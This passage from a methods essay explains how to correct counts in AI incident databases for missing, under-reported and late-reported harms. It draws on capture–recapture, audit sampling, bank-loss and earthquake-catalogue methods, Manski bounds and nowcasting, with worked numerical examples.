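Friedman also checked the assumption against nearly complete records of US deaths in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. In all three wars, the power law held down to incidents with one death. This is good evidence that a power law can describe small violent events, although the records cover a modern army rather than the tribes whose casualties Friedman wanted to estimate.

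An AI company could run a similar check if it has full records of one kind of loss, such as refunds for an AI agent's mistaken purchases. It would hide every refund below $1,000, fit a curve to the larger ones, extend the curve below $1,000, and compare the prediction with the hidden refunds. Without such a check, the company has little reason to expect one curve to fit all AI harms, because small losses may come mostly from ordinary errors and large ones from deliberate attacks, which could follow different curves.

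### When the chance of being recorded depends on size

News-based sources have soft thresholds, so they miss some incidents at every size. The analyst then needs a second curve, G(x), for the chance that an incident of size x is recorded. The density of the recorded severities becomes

f(x)G(x) ÷ (the integral of f(x)G(x) over all x)

A hard cut-off is the special case in which G(x) jumps from 0 to 1 at u.

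Ignoring a soft threshold distorts the estimated exponent as well as the count. Smaller incidents are more likely to be missing, so large ones seem too common and the estimated exponent is too low. If the true exponent is 1.5 but the estimate is 1.0, extending the curve down to a tenth of the cut-off multiplies the count by 10 instead of about 32.

de Fontnouvelle and colleagues applied this model to the two databases of publicly reported bank losses. They assumed that losses above $1 million follow a Pareto curve and that the chance of being recorded rises with the logarithm of the loss along an S-shaped logistic curve. By their estimates, a loss had to reach about $86 million to have an even chance of appearing in either database.

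| | OpRisk Analytics | OpVantage |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that 1% of recorded losses exceed | $302 million | $388 million |
| Loss that 1% of all losses above $1 million exceed, after correction | $19 million | $21 million |
| Tail exponent after correction | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Someone who took the press reports at face value would have overestimated this measure of extreme losses by a factor of more than 15. The results barely changed when the researchers used only losses above $2 million, $5 million or $10 million. The close match between the databases is weaker support than a match between independent databases would be, because both vendors drew on similar news sources.

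The main difficulty is that the recorded data depend on the product of f(x) and G(x). A database may contain few small losses because they are rare or because they seldom become public, and only the assumed shapes of the two curves separate these explanations. In the bank study, recorded losses differed significantly between lines of business, such as retail banking and trading, but the researchers could not tell whether the losses themselves differed or only the chance that they were reported. The same doubt would apply if the recorded harms from AI trading systems were larger than those from AI customer service.

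### Iraq's recorded deaths

A second list of incidents can show how the chance of being recorded changes with an incident's size, without assuming the shape of that relationship. WikiLeaks made such a check possible for Iraq Body Count, which collects press and other reports of civilian deaths in Iraq, when it released the US military's incident logs in 2010. Carpenter, Fuller and Roberts (2013), in *WikiLeaks and Iraq Body Count*, took a sample of the fatal incidents in the logs and looked for each one in Iraq Body Count. They found likely matches for 94.1% of incidents with at least 20 deaths, but for only 17.4% of those with one death.

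Iraq Body Count did its own matching and found a much weaker effect. It matched 74% of the single killings, according to Ball and Price's *Revisiting the analysis of event size bias in the Iraq Body Count*. Both analyses matched about 95% of the largest incidents.

To correct for a soft threshold, an analyst divides the number of recorded incidents of each size by the chance that an incident of that size is recorded. The disagreement over that chance therefore has a large effect on the corrected count. If a database held 1,000 single killings, a match rate of 17.4% would imply a true total of about 5,700, and a rate of 74% would imply about 1,350.

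Much of the dispute concerns composite records, which also cause problems in AI incident databases. One Iraq Body Count entry covers 35 bodies found across Baghdad on 1 November 2006. The military logs for that day also list 35 bodies, spread over 27 reports. Iraq Body Count treated these as the same deaths. Ball and Price think some probably were different deaths, and that Iraq Body Count matched too many records. They also think Carpenter and colleagues probably missed some true matches, partly because they worked from a summary of the logs. The true rate for single killings may therefore lie between the two figures. The military logs are also incomplete, and capture–recapture methods are meant to estimate the number of deaths missing from both lists.

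Iraq Body Count accepts that an incident's size affects its chance of being recorded. Its early assessment, *Iraq War Logs* (2010), estimated that the logs contained 15,000 previously unknown civilian deaths, most of them in incidents with one to three deaths.

Ball and Price looked for signs of the same bias in the database by counting the sources behind each event. Events with one victim averaged 2.8 sources, those with 6 to 14 victims averaged 7.6, and those with 15 or more averaged 12.5. More than a quarter of the single-victim events had only one source. If many small events have just one source, many others probably have none. Their original article, *Big Data, Selection Bias, and the Statistical Patterns of Mortality in Conflict* (2014), found a much smaller difference because it relied on the public version of the data, which omits some sources.

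An analyst could make the same comparison with the news reports attached to AI incidents, but only as a rough warning. Because journalists follow one another's stories, Ball and Price know of no way to estimate an incident's chance of being recorded from its number of sources.

### Finding where a record becomes complete

Seismologists face a similar problem, since their instruments miss small earthquakes. They look for the completeness magnitude, the size above which a catalogue contains practically every earthquake. To find it, they use the Gutenberg–Richter law, which gives the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude M as 10^(a − bM). The slope b is usually close to 1, so lowering M by one gives about ten times as many earthquakes. On a logarithmic chart, the counts follow a straight line down to the completeness magnitude, then drop below that line because the catalogue is missing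 events.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Magnitude Completeness in Earthquake Catalogs*, compare nine ways to find that point. They include these four approaches:

- **Maximum curvature:** take the magnitude with the most recorded earthquakes, on the reasoning that counts should keep rising as magnitude drops.
- **Goodness of fit:** find how far the cut-off can drop before the straight line stops matching the observed counts to within 5% or 10%.
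- **Slope stability:** raise the cut-off until the estimated slope stops changing by more than its margin of error.
- **Entire range:** keep all the data, and fit the straight line together with a curve for the chance of detecting smaller earthquakes.

In simulated catalogues, a version of the slope-stability method did best and was the only method to give reliable results with as few as 300 earthquakes above the completeness magnitude.

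The same test works for any harm whose size can be expressed as a number. The invented figures below extend the fraud example to a database that also records some smaller frauds.

| Cut-off | Frauds above it | Estimated exponent | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 300 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| $30,000 | 210 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| $100,000 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| $300,000 | 33 | 1.05 | 0.18 |
| $1 million | 10 | 0.90 | 0.28 |

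The exponent rises until the cut-off reaches $100,000 and then stays close to 1, so the database appears to miss frauds below that size. Extending the curve down from $100,000 gives an estimated 1,000 frauds above $10,000, and the database holds 300, or 30%, of them. The first row has the smallest standard error but the worst estimate. A higher cut-off reduces the bias but leaves less data. *Is Earthquake Replenishment Sufficient for Unbiased b-Value Estimation?* (2026) describes the same trade-off for earthquakes. This example has only 100 frauds above the chosen cut-off, far fewer than the 300 events in the simulations, and many collections of AI harms would be smaller still.

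The test finds the size above which an event's chance of being recorded stops changing, but that chance need not be 100%. If victims settled half of all large frauds in secret, whatever the amount, the line would be just as straight and the database would still miss half of them. Seismologists can be confident that their instruments catch every large earthquake, but the bank researchers list confidential legal settlements among the reasons losses go unrecorded. AI companies can also settle in private.

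The completeness threshold can also change over time. For earthquakes, *Improve the estimate of the b-value in regional catalogs* (2025) explains that it jumps after a large shock, when the shaking hides small aftershocks, and then declines with the logarithm of time. A major AI scandal might similarly raise the threshold if it crowds minor stories out of the news, or lower it if it makes journalists look for more of them. The safest remedy is to estimate the threshold for each period and use the highest one throughout. Seismologists have also developed methods that use only earthquakes larger than one recorded earlier, since instruments that detected the smaller one would probably detect the larger one too.

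### Harms without a common scale

All of these calculations need a number for the size of each harm. Fraud losses and deaths have one, but a deepfake, a wrongful arrest and a delusion encouraged by a chatbot have no shared unit. Databases often don't record severity either. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reviewed the fields in the AIID, AIAAIC and other collections, and had to add a severity field.

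MIT's AI Incident Tracker does rate severity. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, used a version with 1,498 incidents. Each incident has 30 ratings, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm in each of ten categories, such as physical, financial and privacy harm. The ratings are ordered classes, so a severe harm is worse than a moderate one, but nobody knows by how much. *AI Harmonics* (2025), which proposes a method for assessing AI risks, adds that the distance between psychological, financial and physical harms may have no meaningful size.

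An analyst cannot solve this problem by assigning numbers to the severity classes. Minor, moderate and severe could be scored as 1, 2 and 3 or, just as reasonably, as 1, 10 and 100. The second scale would give a much smaller tail exponent and a different estimate of how many incidents are missing.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, places different harms on one five-level scale, with examples for each kind of harm. The top level includes more than a million deaths, financial losses of $100 billion to $10 trillion, and a total surveillance state. Such a scale helps people give consistent ratings, but it contains value judgements. The top level starts at about a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which implies a value of $100,000 per death. It also covers a hundredfold range of losses, so harms could become far worse without changing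 level.

Analysts can still correct incident counts grouped into ordered severity classes if someone has measured the share of cases reported in each class, for example by auditing a sample. The table uses invented figures for injuries involving one kind of AI product.

| Severity class | Recorded | Reported share, from an audit | Estimated incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 8 | 80% | 10 |
| Serious injury | 30 | 30% | 100 |
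| Minor injury | 60 | 5% | 1,200 |

This calculation doesn't require distances between the classes or a curve. Its weakness is that minor injuries make up most of the total, and their reported share is the hardest to measure. If the audit had found that 4% of minor injuries were reported instead of 5%, the estimate for minor injuries would be 1,500, and the total would rise from 1,310 to 1,610. Publishing the three estimates separately is better than giving only their sum.

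An audit that covers only deaths can still give a lower bound on injuries, if we assume that the source is no more likely to record an injury than a death. The source then records at most 80% of injuries, the share it records for deaths, so there were at least 38 serious injuries and 75 minor ones. The bound is weak, and the assumption may not hold, because the hospital audits show that more severe events are not always more likely to be recorded.

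## Estimating the incidents that no source recorded

A severity correction can estimate how many incidents were too small for a source to record, but not how many large ones stayed hidden, such as frauds that companies settled privately. The OECD accepts that its own monitor probably captures only a subset of the incidents that occur. To estimate the rest, an analyst can compare overlapping lists, search a random sample of records, model the share of incidents that get reported, or set bounds on the total.

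### Two overlapping lists

Capture–recapture began as a way to count wild animals. Ecologists catch some animals, tag them, release them and later catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch have tags, the first batch was probably about a third of the population.

For incidents, appearing on a list takes the place of being caught. Suppose list A holds 200 incidents, list B holds 150, and 60 appear on both. List A therefore contains 40% of the incidents on list B. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500. In general,

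estimated total = incidents on list A × incidents on list B ÷ incidents on both

| | On list B | Not on list B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On list A | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not on list A | 90 | 210 (estimated) | 300 (estimated) |
| Total | 150 | 350 (estimated) | 500 (estimated) |

The lists hold 290 different incidents between them, which leaves an estimated 210 on neither. The 95% range for the total is about 420 to 580, but that allows only for chance. The estimate also depends on four assumptions:

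- **A closed population.** Both lists must cover the same period, places and kinds of incident. If 50 of the incidents on list B are near misses, which list A excludes, those 50 can never overlap. Without them, the estimate is 200 × 100 ÷ 60 = 333.
- **Correct matching.** If the analyst overlooks 15 of the 60 matches, the estimate rises to 667. If the analyst wrongly matches 15 extra pairs, it falls to 400.
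- **Independent lists.** An incident's presence on one list must not affect its chance of appearing on the other.
- **Equal chances.** Every incident must have the same chance of appearing on a given list. If the lists are otherwise independent, it is enough for one of them to meet this condition.

Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* that analysts generally cannot check their assumptions about how the lists are related against the data.

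### Why AI incident databases break the assumptions

Suppose 1,000 AI incidents occur, 200 of them newsworthy and 800 obscure. Two databases each record 80% of the newsworthy incidents and 5% of the obscure ones.

| | Incidents | On each list | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsworthy | 200 | 160 | 128 |
| Obscure | 800 | 40 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 130 |

The estimate is 200 × 200 ÷ 130, or about 308. Since the databases hold 270 different incidents, an analyst would conclude that only 38 are missing, when the true number is 730. The databases overlap heavily because both record mainly newsworthy incidents, and this overlap makes them look nearly complete.

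In this example, neither database copies from the other, and each newsworthy incident has an independent chance of entering each one. Real databases are probably less independent. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and OECD AIM draw on substantially overlapping sources, so a single widely read article can put an incident in both.

Matching the records is also hard. Allmendinger and colleagues combined the AIID, AIAAIC and OECD AIM into 9,001 incidents, partly by joining records that cite the same article. A shared article is good evidence that two records describe the same incident, but it also suggests that the incident reached both databases in the same way.

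To match other records, they looked for similar wording and dates no more than 45 days apart. That window may be too short. Where they knew both the date a harm began and the date a database listed for it, the listed date was a median of 117 days later. If one database uses the date of the harm and another uses the date of a lawsuit, the analyst may miss the match. They also told their language model to keep records apart when it was unsure, because wrongly merging two records erases an incident. That rule is sensible for building a collection, but it understates the overlap and would raise a capture–recapture estimate.

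Shared sources make the estimate too low, and missed matches make it too high. Nobody appears to have published a capture–recapture estimate for AI incidents. The combined collection is public and would be a reasonable place to start, but anyone using it would need to check the matches by hand and account for the shared sources.

### Strata and extra lists

One remedy is to divide the incidents into groups with similar chances of being recorded and estimate the total for each group separately. In the example, the estimates are 160 × 160 ÷ 128 = 200 for newsworthy incidents and 40 × 40 ÷ 2 = 800 for obscure ones, which add up to the true total of 1,000.

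The second figure is very fragile because it depends on two shared incidents. With one shared incident it would be 1,600, and with four it would be 400. The databases also have about a one in seven chance of sharing no obscure incidents, in which case the formula gives no estimate.

Analysts also have to sort incidents by recorded features, such as country, type of harm or company size, because they can't sort them by newsworthiness directly. Some databases lack these features. *The Agent Incident Registry*, for example, does not record the country of an incident or the language of its source.

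A third list helps in a different way, because it shows how strongly the other lists are related. With three lists, an incident can have one of eight patterns, from "on all three" to "on none", and the analyst can count seven of them. A log-linear model treats the logarithm of the expected number in each pattern as a sum. It has a baseline, a term for each list, and a term for each pair of lists that overlap more or less than chance would predict. If the model includes all three pairs, the estimated number of incidents on no list is

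(on all three × only on A × only on B × only on C) ÷ (only on A and B × only on A and C × only on B and C)

Suppose a third database has the same recording rates as the first two. On average, 102.5 incidents would appear in all three databases, 27.5 in each pair but not the third, and 42.5 in each database alone. The formula gives 102.5 × 42.5³ ÷ 27.5³, or about 378 missing incidents, for a total of about 691. A model without the pair terms would give a total of only about 334.

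Adding the third list more than doubles the two-list estimate, but it is still 31% too low. The model assumes that the link between two lists is equally strong among incidents on the third list and incidents off it, which is false here. The analyst could not discover this from the data, because fitting the model uses all seven visible patterns of list membership, leaving none to test the assumption. A list that finds incidents by a different route, such as court records or consumer complaints, would help more than another news database.

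When an analyst cannot remove the link between the lists, the estimate may still be usable as a lower bound, but only if the lists tend to record the same incidents and incidents are matched accurately across them. The estimate of 308 is far too low, but it is a valid lower bound and slightly closer to the true total than the 270 recorded incidents.

Lists that specialise in different incidents instead make the estimate too high. Suppose two countries have 500 incidents each, and each has a database that records 40% of its own country's incidents and 2% of the other's. Each database holds 210 incidents and they share 8, so the estimate is about 5,500 when the true total is 1,000. Estimating each country separately would remove this error, but each estimate would depend on only four shared incidents. An English-language database and a Chinese-language one could easily produce the same kind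 of error.

### Migrant deaths in the Mediterranean

Zens and Sigman (2026) give a real example of dealing with related lists in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*. They used records from the International Organization for Migration (IOM), a UN body, of incidents between 2014 and 2025 in which migrants died or went missing at sea. The IOM notes the sources for each incident, and Zens and Sigman sorted these sources into four lists: international organisations, governments, charities and other non-governmental groups, and the media. International organisations had reported 72% of the recorded incidents, the media 30%, non-governmental groups 17%, and governments 11%.

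Their model assumes that incidents belong to several unobserved groups, called latent classes. Incidents in each class have their own chance of appearing on each list and their own typical number of deaths. For example, a small dinghy that sinks far offshore may leave few traces, while the loss of a crowded fishing boat may bring in several agencies. The lists are independent within each class but related overall, as with the databases in the example of newsworthy and obscure incidents. Unlike in that example, Zens and Sigman inferred the classes from the data. They also divided the period into 24 strata, a summer and a winter for each year, and let the mix of classes vary between strata.

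| | Recorded | Median estimate | 95% range | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1,562 | 2,482 | 2,170 to 2,952 | 53% to 72% |
| Dead or missing people | 25,712 | 35,521 | 31,922 to 41,413 | 62% to 81% |

Under the model, the chance that at least one list records an incident is just over 60% for incidents with few deaths and about 75% for larger ones. The records therefore cover a larger share of the deaths than of the incidents.

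The results changed little when Zens and Sigman regrouped the sources into three or five lists, changed the strata or tried 243 other sets of starting assumptions. The main exception was a sparse version with five lists, which gave a somewhat higher range for deaths. A simpler model that treated the lists as independent mostly gave totals in the lower part of the main ranges, as expected if the lists tend to report the same incidents. Zens and Sigman also tried simpler models that allowed for links between lists, but these often failed to produce stable estimates because too few incidents fell into each pattern.

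This stability suggests that the modelling choices had little effect on the estimate, but every version used the same records. A boat that sinks unseen with everyone aboard has almost no chance of appearing on any list, so the overlap between lists, which comes from better-documented incidents, is little help in estimating how many such sinkings there are.

The four lists also come from a single database. If IOM staff found one report of a sinking and did not note the others, the lists would seem to overlap less than they do. Zens and Sigman expect this error to make their estimate of hidden incidents too low, but the two-list formula suggests it would make the estimate too high. In the first example, suppose 30 of the 60 shared incidents were each missing from one list, 15 from each. The lists would then hold 185 and 135 incidents and share 30, and the estimate would rise from 500 to about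 830. Zens and Sigman's model is more complex than this formula, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

Researchers could try the same approach on the AIID by sorting its sources into news reports, court filings, company statements and academic work. Missing sources would probably be a worse problem there, because AIID contributors do not always look for every report of an incident.

### Searching a random sample

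An audit sample avoids the need to guess how lists are related. The analyst draws records at random and checks each one for an incident, so an obscure incident is as likely to enter the sample as a famous one. Ge and colleagues developed a version of this method for a cancer registry in the US state of Georgia, where an existing reporting system flags some of the patients whose cancer has returned. They drew 200 breast cancer patients at random, and trained staff checked those patients' medical records. In its simplest form, the estimate is

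estimated total = incidents already reported + incidents found only by the audit ÷ share of records sampled

Suppose a company holds 1,000,000 conversations that nobody has reported as incidents. Reviewers read 10,000 of them, or 1%, and find 5 incidents. The estimated number of unreported incidents is 5 ÷ 0.01 = 500. The 95% range is roughly 160 to 1,170, because a sample could plausibly contain 5 incidents if the expected number were anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7. If users had already reported 40 other incidents, the estimated total would be 540 and the reported share would be about 7% (range 3% to 20%).

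The estimate's precision depends mainly on how many incidents the reviewers find. If they read 40,000 conversations and found 20 incidents, the estimate would still be 500, but the range would narrow to roughly 305 to 770. If they read 10,000 and found none, there could still be up to about 300 unreported incidents.

Reviewers can find incidents faster by concentrating on conversations that an automated classifier flags as suspicious, but they still have to sample the rest. If they read 5,000 of 990,000 unflagged conversations, each incident they find in that sample represents 198 in the estimate.

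Reviewers' mistakes matter more when incidents are rare. If reviewers wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in a thousand as an incident, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 10 false incidents, twice the total found in the example. A second reviewer should therefore check every conversation labelled as an incident. If reviewers recognised only 80% of real incidents, the estimate would need to rise from 500 to 625.

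The existing reports may also contain false alarms. To correct for these, Ge and colleagues multiply the number of reports by the proportion that are real, which they estimate from the reported cases in the random sample. A 1% sample would contain too few of the company's 40 reports to estimate that proportion, but reviewers could check all 40. If 32 were real, the estimated total would be 532.

This kind of audit needs a complete set of records to sample from, and outsiders rarely have one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and the companies that deploy AI can collect full data on incidents in their own systems, but outsiders cannot analyse data that is kept internal. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, recommend working with those companies to obtain audit data instead of relying only on public databases.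 A regulator with the power to demand records could draw the sample itself, so the company could not choose which conversations the reviewers see.

Even with full access, an audit can find only what the records show. A log may show that a chatbot encouraged self-harm but not whether the user was later injured. For harms that are common enough, such as sexual deepfakes made without consent, researchers can instead survey a random sample of the public. Mengesha and colleagues recommend such surveys, along with data from AI companies, for harms that incident reports can't capture.

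### Modelling incidents and reporting together

Some statistical models estimate the incident rate and the reported share at the same time. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* describes one with two linked equations:

- The logarithm of the expected number of incidents depends on variables that affect how often incidents happen.
- The log-odds of an incident being reported depend on other variables, which affect how complete reporting is.

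The expected recorded count is the product of the two results, as in the count identity.

The paper applies the model to tuberculosis in 557 regions of Brazil from 2012 to 2014. Unemployment, crowding, urbanisation and the indigenous share of the population help predict the number of cases. The proportion of patients who start treatment within a day helps predict the share of cases reported, because a well-resourced local programme should both treat and report cases promptly. The share reported in regions with very slow treatment was about two thirds of the share in regions with very prompt treatment.

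The variables can show where reporting is better or worse, but not its overall level, because the counts depend only on the product of the incident rate and the reported share. The researchers therefore needed outside information, and used World Health Organization estimates that Brazil had detected 91%, 84% and 87% of its cases in the three years. From these they set a prior, a range of plausible values that the model combines with the data. It centred on a reported share of about 88% for a typical region and ran from roughly 70% to 96%. Using this prior, they estimated that tens of thousands of cases a year could have gone unreported.

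The paper also tested the method on simulated data with known true counts. The model's 95% ranges were reliable unless the prior was both narrow and far from the truth. Knowing that some of the counts were complete reduced the uncertainty more than narrowing the prior did. This suggests that, for AI, a thorough audit of a few companies or regions would help more than a confident expert guess about the average share of incidents that get reported.

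Fitting the model also does not show which equation a variable belongs in. Suppose an analyst uses the number of technology journalists in each country to predict the share of AI incidents that get reported. Countries with more of these journalists may also use more AI. If the model does not account for that use separately, the extra incidents it causes will appear in the estimates as better reporting.

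*Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019) extends the approach to counts that also arrive late, but it also needs an informative prior. AI researchers have no equivalent of the Brazilian detection figures. If the reported share could plausibly be from 1% to 50%, then 100 recorded incidents imply a total between 200 and 10,000, and a more elaborate model will not narrow that range much without better information.

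### Bounds without a reporting model

When no assumption about reporting is defensible, an analyst can calculate the highest and lowest values that the missing incidents would allow. These limits are often called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. Srivastava and Sah suggest using them with the AIID to test whether systems that are more automated cause more harm, and note that the bounds widen as the share of unreported incidents grows.

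The simplest case is a proportion. Suppose 60% of the incidents in a database involve chatbots. The true proportion is lowest if none of the unreported incidents involve chatbots, and highest if all of them do.

| Incidents unreported | Lowest possible chatbot share | Highest possible chatbot share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 64% |
| 50% | 30% | 80% |
| 90% | 6% | 96% |

If nothing is assumed about the unreported incidents, the lowest and highest possible values for a harm type's share of all incidents always differ by the unreported share. If a database misses 90% of incidents, an analyst can infer almost nothing about all incidents from its breakdown by type of harm without some reason to think the missing ones are similar.

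The total number of incidents is at least the clean recorded count and at most the exposure. If a database holds 100 incidents from a million conversations, with at most one incident in each, the true number is between 100 and a million. If audits of comparable harms support assuming that 2% to 50% of incidents are reported, the range narrows to between 200 and 5,000.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. By that rule, the range of 200 to 5,000 is narrow enough to report, but the range of 100 to a million is not. Even the wider range is enough for some decisions. If a regulator has promised to investigate any product involved in more than 50 incidents a year, 100 verified incidents in a year would trigger an investigation, however many others went unrecorded.

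## Correcting for late reports

Some recent incidents are missing from a database because their reports haven't arrived yet, so the count for the latest period looks too low compared with earlier ones. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap can be in ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protest whose staff release weekly updates. On 30 June 2024, ACLED held 445 events in Africa for the week beginning 17 June. By late December, it held 870 for the same week.

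Events with more deaths also tended to enter ACLED sooner, and events in countries with tighter control of politics and information tended to enter later. The newest data therefore undercounted events and overstated their average severity. For AI incidents, this severity bias could go in either direction, because a fatal crash makes the news within hours but OpenAI's disclosure process takes longest for the most complex cases.

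### Three dates for one incident

Suppose a chatbot gives a user dangerous advice in March 2025, a newspaper reports the user's injury in November, and editors add the case to a database in February 2026. The incident has three dates:

- **Event date:** March 2025, when the harm happened.
- **Publication date:** November 2025, when the first report appeared.
- **Entry date:** February 2026, when the database added it.

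The incident belongs in the 2025 count, but an analyst who counts by entry date would put it in 2026. To correct a database's counts, the analyst needs the delay from event to entry, which is 11 months here. The delay from event to publication is only eight months, because it leaves out the time editors took to find and process the story. The "Reporting Lag" chart on the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page shows the shorter delay, from event to publication.

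When AIID editors fall back on an article's publication date for the event date, as Atherton and McGregor allow, the recorded delay to publication is zero, however long the harm went unnoticed. An analyst should leave such records out when estimating delays but still count them as incidents.

The date a record entered a database can be hard to recover later. ACLED's timestamp changes whenever staff edit a record, so Razakason and colleagues downloaded the data every Sunday for 11 months and noted when each event first appeared. Anyone who plans to track AI incidents would likewise benefit from saving dated copies of the databases, starting now.

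### The correction step by step

Epidemiologists call this kind of correction nowcasting. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version based on the chain ladder, which insurers use to estimate claims that have not yet arrived. The table applies it to an invented database as it stood on 31 December 2026. For simplicity, no report takes more than two calendar years to arrive.

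| Year of harm | Added the same year | Added the next year | Added two years later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 120 | 60 | 20 | 200 |
| 2024 | 150 | 75 | 25 | 250 |
| 2025 | 180 | 90 | not yet known | 270 |
| 2026 | 300 | not yet known | not yet known | 300 |

1. **Tabulate the incidents by event date and entry date.** The filled cells form what statisticians call a reporting triangle.
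2. **Estimate the share that arrives within each delay.** The rows for 2023 and 2024 are complete. In both, 60% of incidents arrived in the same year and 90% by the end of the next.
3. **Divide each recent count by the share that should have arrived by now.** The estimate for 2025 is 270 ÷ 0.9 = 300, and the estimate for 2026 is 300 ÷ 0.6 = 500.
4. **Attach an interval.** Chance variation in the counts and in the estimated 60% gives a 95% range of about 450 to 550 for 2026.

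The recorded count rose by 11% between 2025 and 2026, from 270 to 300. The corrected count rose by 67%, from 300 to 500.

The range in step 4 is too narrow if the pattern of delays can change. If only 50% of the 2026 incidents have been reported so far, the true figure is 600, and if 70% have, it is about 430. Johnson and colleagues allow for this by measuring the method's past errors. They repeat the estimate for a series of earlier dates, using only the data available at the time, and compare the results with the counts that eventually came in. When they tested the method on German COVID-19 hospital admissions, their 95% intervals contained the later figure 96% of the time.

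The method needs a long history, by default three times as long as the longest reporting delay. If reports of AI incidents can take two years to arrive, that means six years of data, and the invented table has only four. The analyst would also have to tabulate by month or quarter to have enough past estimates to check.

A quicker check is to compare the counts for each year after the same amount of time. The database held 180 incidents from 2025 at the end of 2025, and 300 from 2026 at the end of 2026, which is also a rise of 67%. The analyst needs entry dates or an old copy of the database, but doesn't need to estimate delays. Like the full correction, this check is reliable only if reports arrive as promptly as they used to.

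### Why the average delay comes out too short

Estimating the delays by pooling every incident in the database overstates the share reported in the same year. Of the 1,020 incidents in the table, 750 (74%) were reported in the year they occurred, but the true share is 60%. Using the pooled shares, the analyst would estimate 282 incidents for 2025 and 408 for 2026, a rise of 44% instead of 67%.

The pooled figure is wrong because an incident from 2026 can be in the table only if its report arrived in 2026. *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* explains the general rule that data read in week T cannot show a delay longer than T − t for an event in week t. Seaman and colleagues describe this truncation in time. Growth makes the bias worse because more of the recorded incidents are then recent, and recent incidents have had time to show only short delays.

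Using only the complete years removes the bias but wastes what the 2025 row shows. A better method works backwards from the longest delay and, at each step, uses every year old enough to show it:

- Among incidents from 2023 and 2024, 45 of the 450 that arrived within two years came in the last of them, or 10%. So 90% had arrived by the end of the year after the harm.
- Among incidents from 2023 to 2025, 225 of the 675 that had arrived by the end of the next year came in that next year, or one third. So two thirds of the 90%, or 60%, arrived in the same year as the harm.

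Statisticians call these fractions reverse-time hazards, and *Nowcast-It*, a toolbox for tracking epidemics, uses them in its estimates.

These calculations cannot detect delays longer than the period the data cover. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* recommends choosing a maximum delay long enough to include almost all reports, and ultimately basing that choice on knowledge of the reporting system. For AI harms that become public through lawsuits, the maximum could be several years.

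### Delays in the AI Incident Database

Abraham and colleagues appear to be among the first to apply a delay correction to AI incidents. They calculated the delay between the incident date and the report date for each AIID record, and discarded delays that were negative or longer than five years, typically 8% to 13% of records. They then fitted a lognormal curve, which matched the delays better than two alternatives, and raised the counts for recent months to allow for reports still to come.

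The mean delay was 170 days for driverless-car incidents, against 17 days for deepfake incidents since 2021. Correcting with one average delay for all AI incidents would therefore raise deepfake counts too much and driverless-car counts too little. Johnson and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in Germany, where reports on children under five arrived faster than those on other patients. Applying the national delays to these children's reports more than doubled the method's error score.

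Abraham and colleagues corrected only the last six months of the driverless-car series and the last four months of the deepfake series, choosing these windows to cover 95% of the observed delays. The deepfake window seems reasonable, since 97.7% of the incidents since 2021 had arrived within four months. The driverless-car window looks too short. Their fitted curve, read in days, has a median of about 17 days, but about 18% of delays are longer than six months and 12% are longer than a year. If the curve is right, counts from seven or eight months before the end of the series were still well short of complete and received no correction.

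Several features of the data could also distort the delays themselves:

- **Follow-up articles.** The 75 driverless-car incidents had 565 reports between them. Only the first report of each incident should count, because an article about a trial years later would make the delay look longer.
- **Time to entry.** AIID report dates are normally publication dates, so the estimates probably leave out the time editors took to add each incident.
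- **Discarded delays.** Some delays of more than five years are surely errors, but others may be real, and removing them shortens the average.
- **Truncation.** Deepfake incidents from before 2019 often took several years to surface. An incident from 2024 that takes that long is not in the data yet, so part of the apparent improvement since then may be an illusion.

Small counts are also hard to correct. The AIID had no driverless-car incidents in 57% of months, and zero divided by any share is still zero. Johnson and colleagues adjust their method for empty periods, but with so few incidents it would be simpler to combine months into quarters or years. Dividing by a very small share also turns one or two early reports into a large estimate. Abraham and colleagues limit this in the deepfake series by never multiplying a count by more than five, and they accept that this will leave the count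 too low if the true delays are longer than they appear.

### Backfilling and old downloads

Editors sometimes add old incidents in batches, which is called backfilling. About 84% of ACLED's African events had been added after 20 weeks, but only about 90% after 100 weeks. Razakason and colleagues attribute most of these long delays to bulk uploads, in which staff added many past events for one country on the same day. They excluded the uploads before modelling the delays. The early AI Incident Database collection also came from a search for past cases, so its long delays are weak evidence of how quickly an incident would reach the database today.

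Backfilling and late reports change the totals for past years. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which charts AIID counts, warns that its figures for earlier years may no longer match the database. A published total therefore reflects only what the database contained on the day of the count.

The best-known trend in AIID data comes from Stanford HAI's annual AI Index. Its chapter *Responsible AI* (2025) gave 233 incidents for 2024, and *Responsible AI* (2026) gave 362 for 2025, "up from 233 in 2024", a rise of 55%. The 2024 figure was the same in both editions, so it probably came from the older download. If so, the incidents for each year may have been counted after about the same delay, and the comparison could be roughly fair. But a reader who found, say, 300 incidents for 2024 in a newer download would calculate a rise of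 only 21%, because late reports for 2024 would have had an extra year to arrive.

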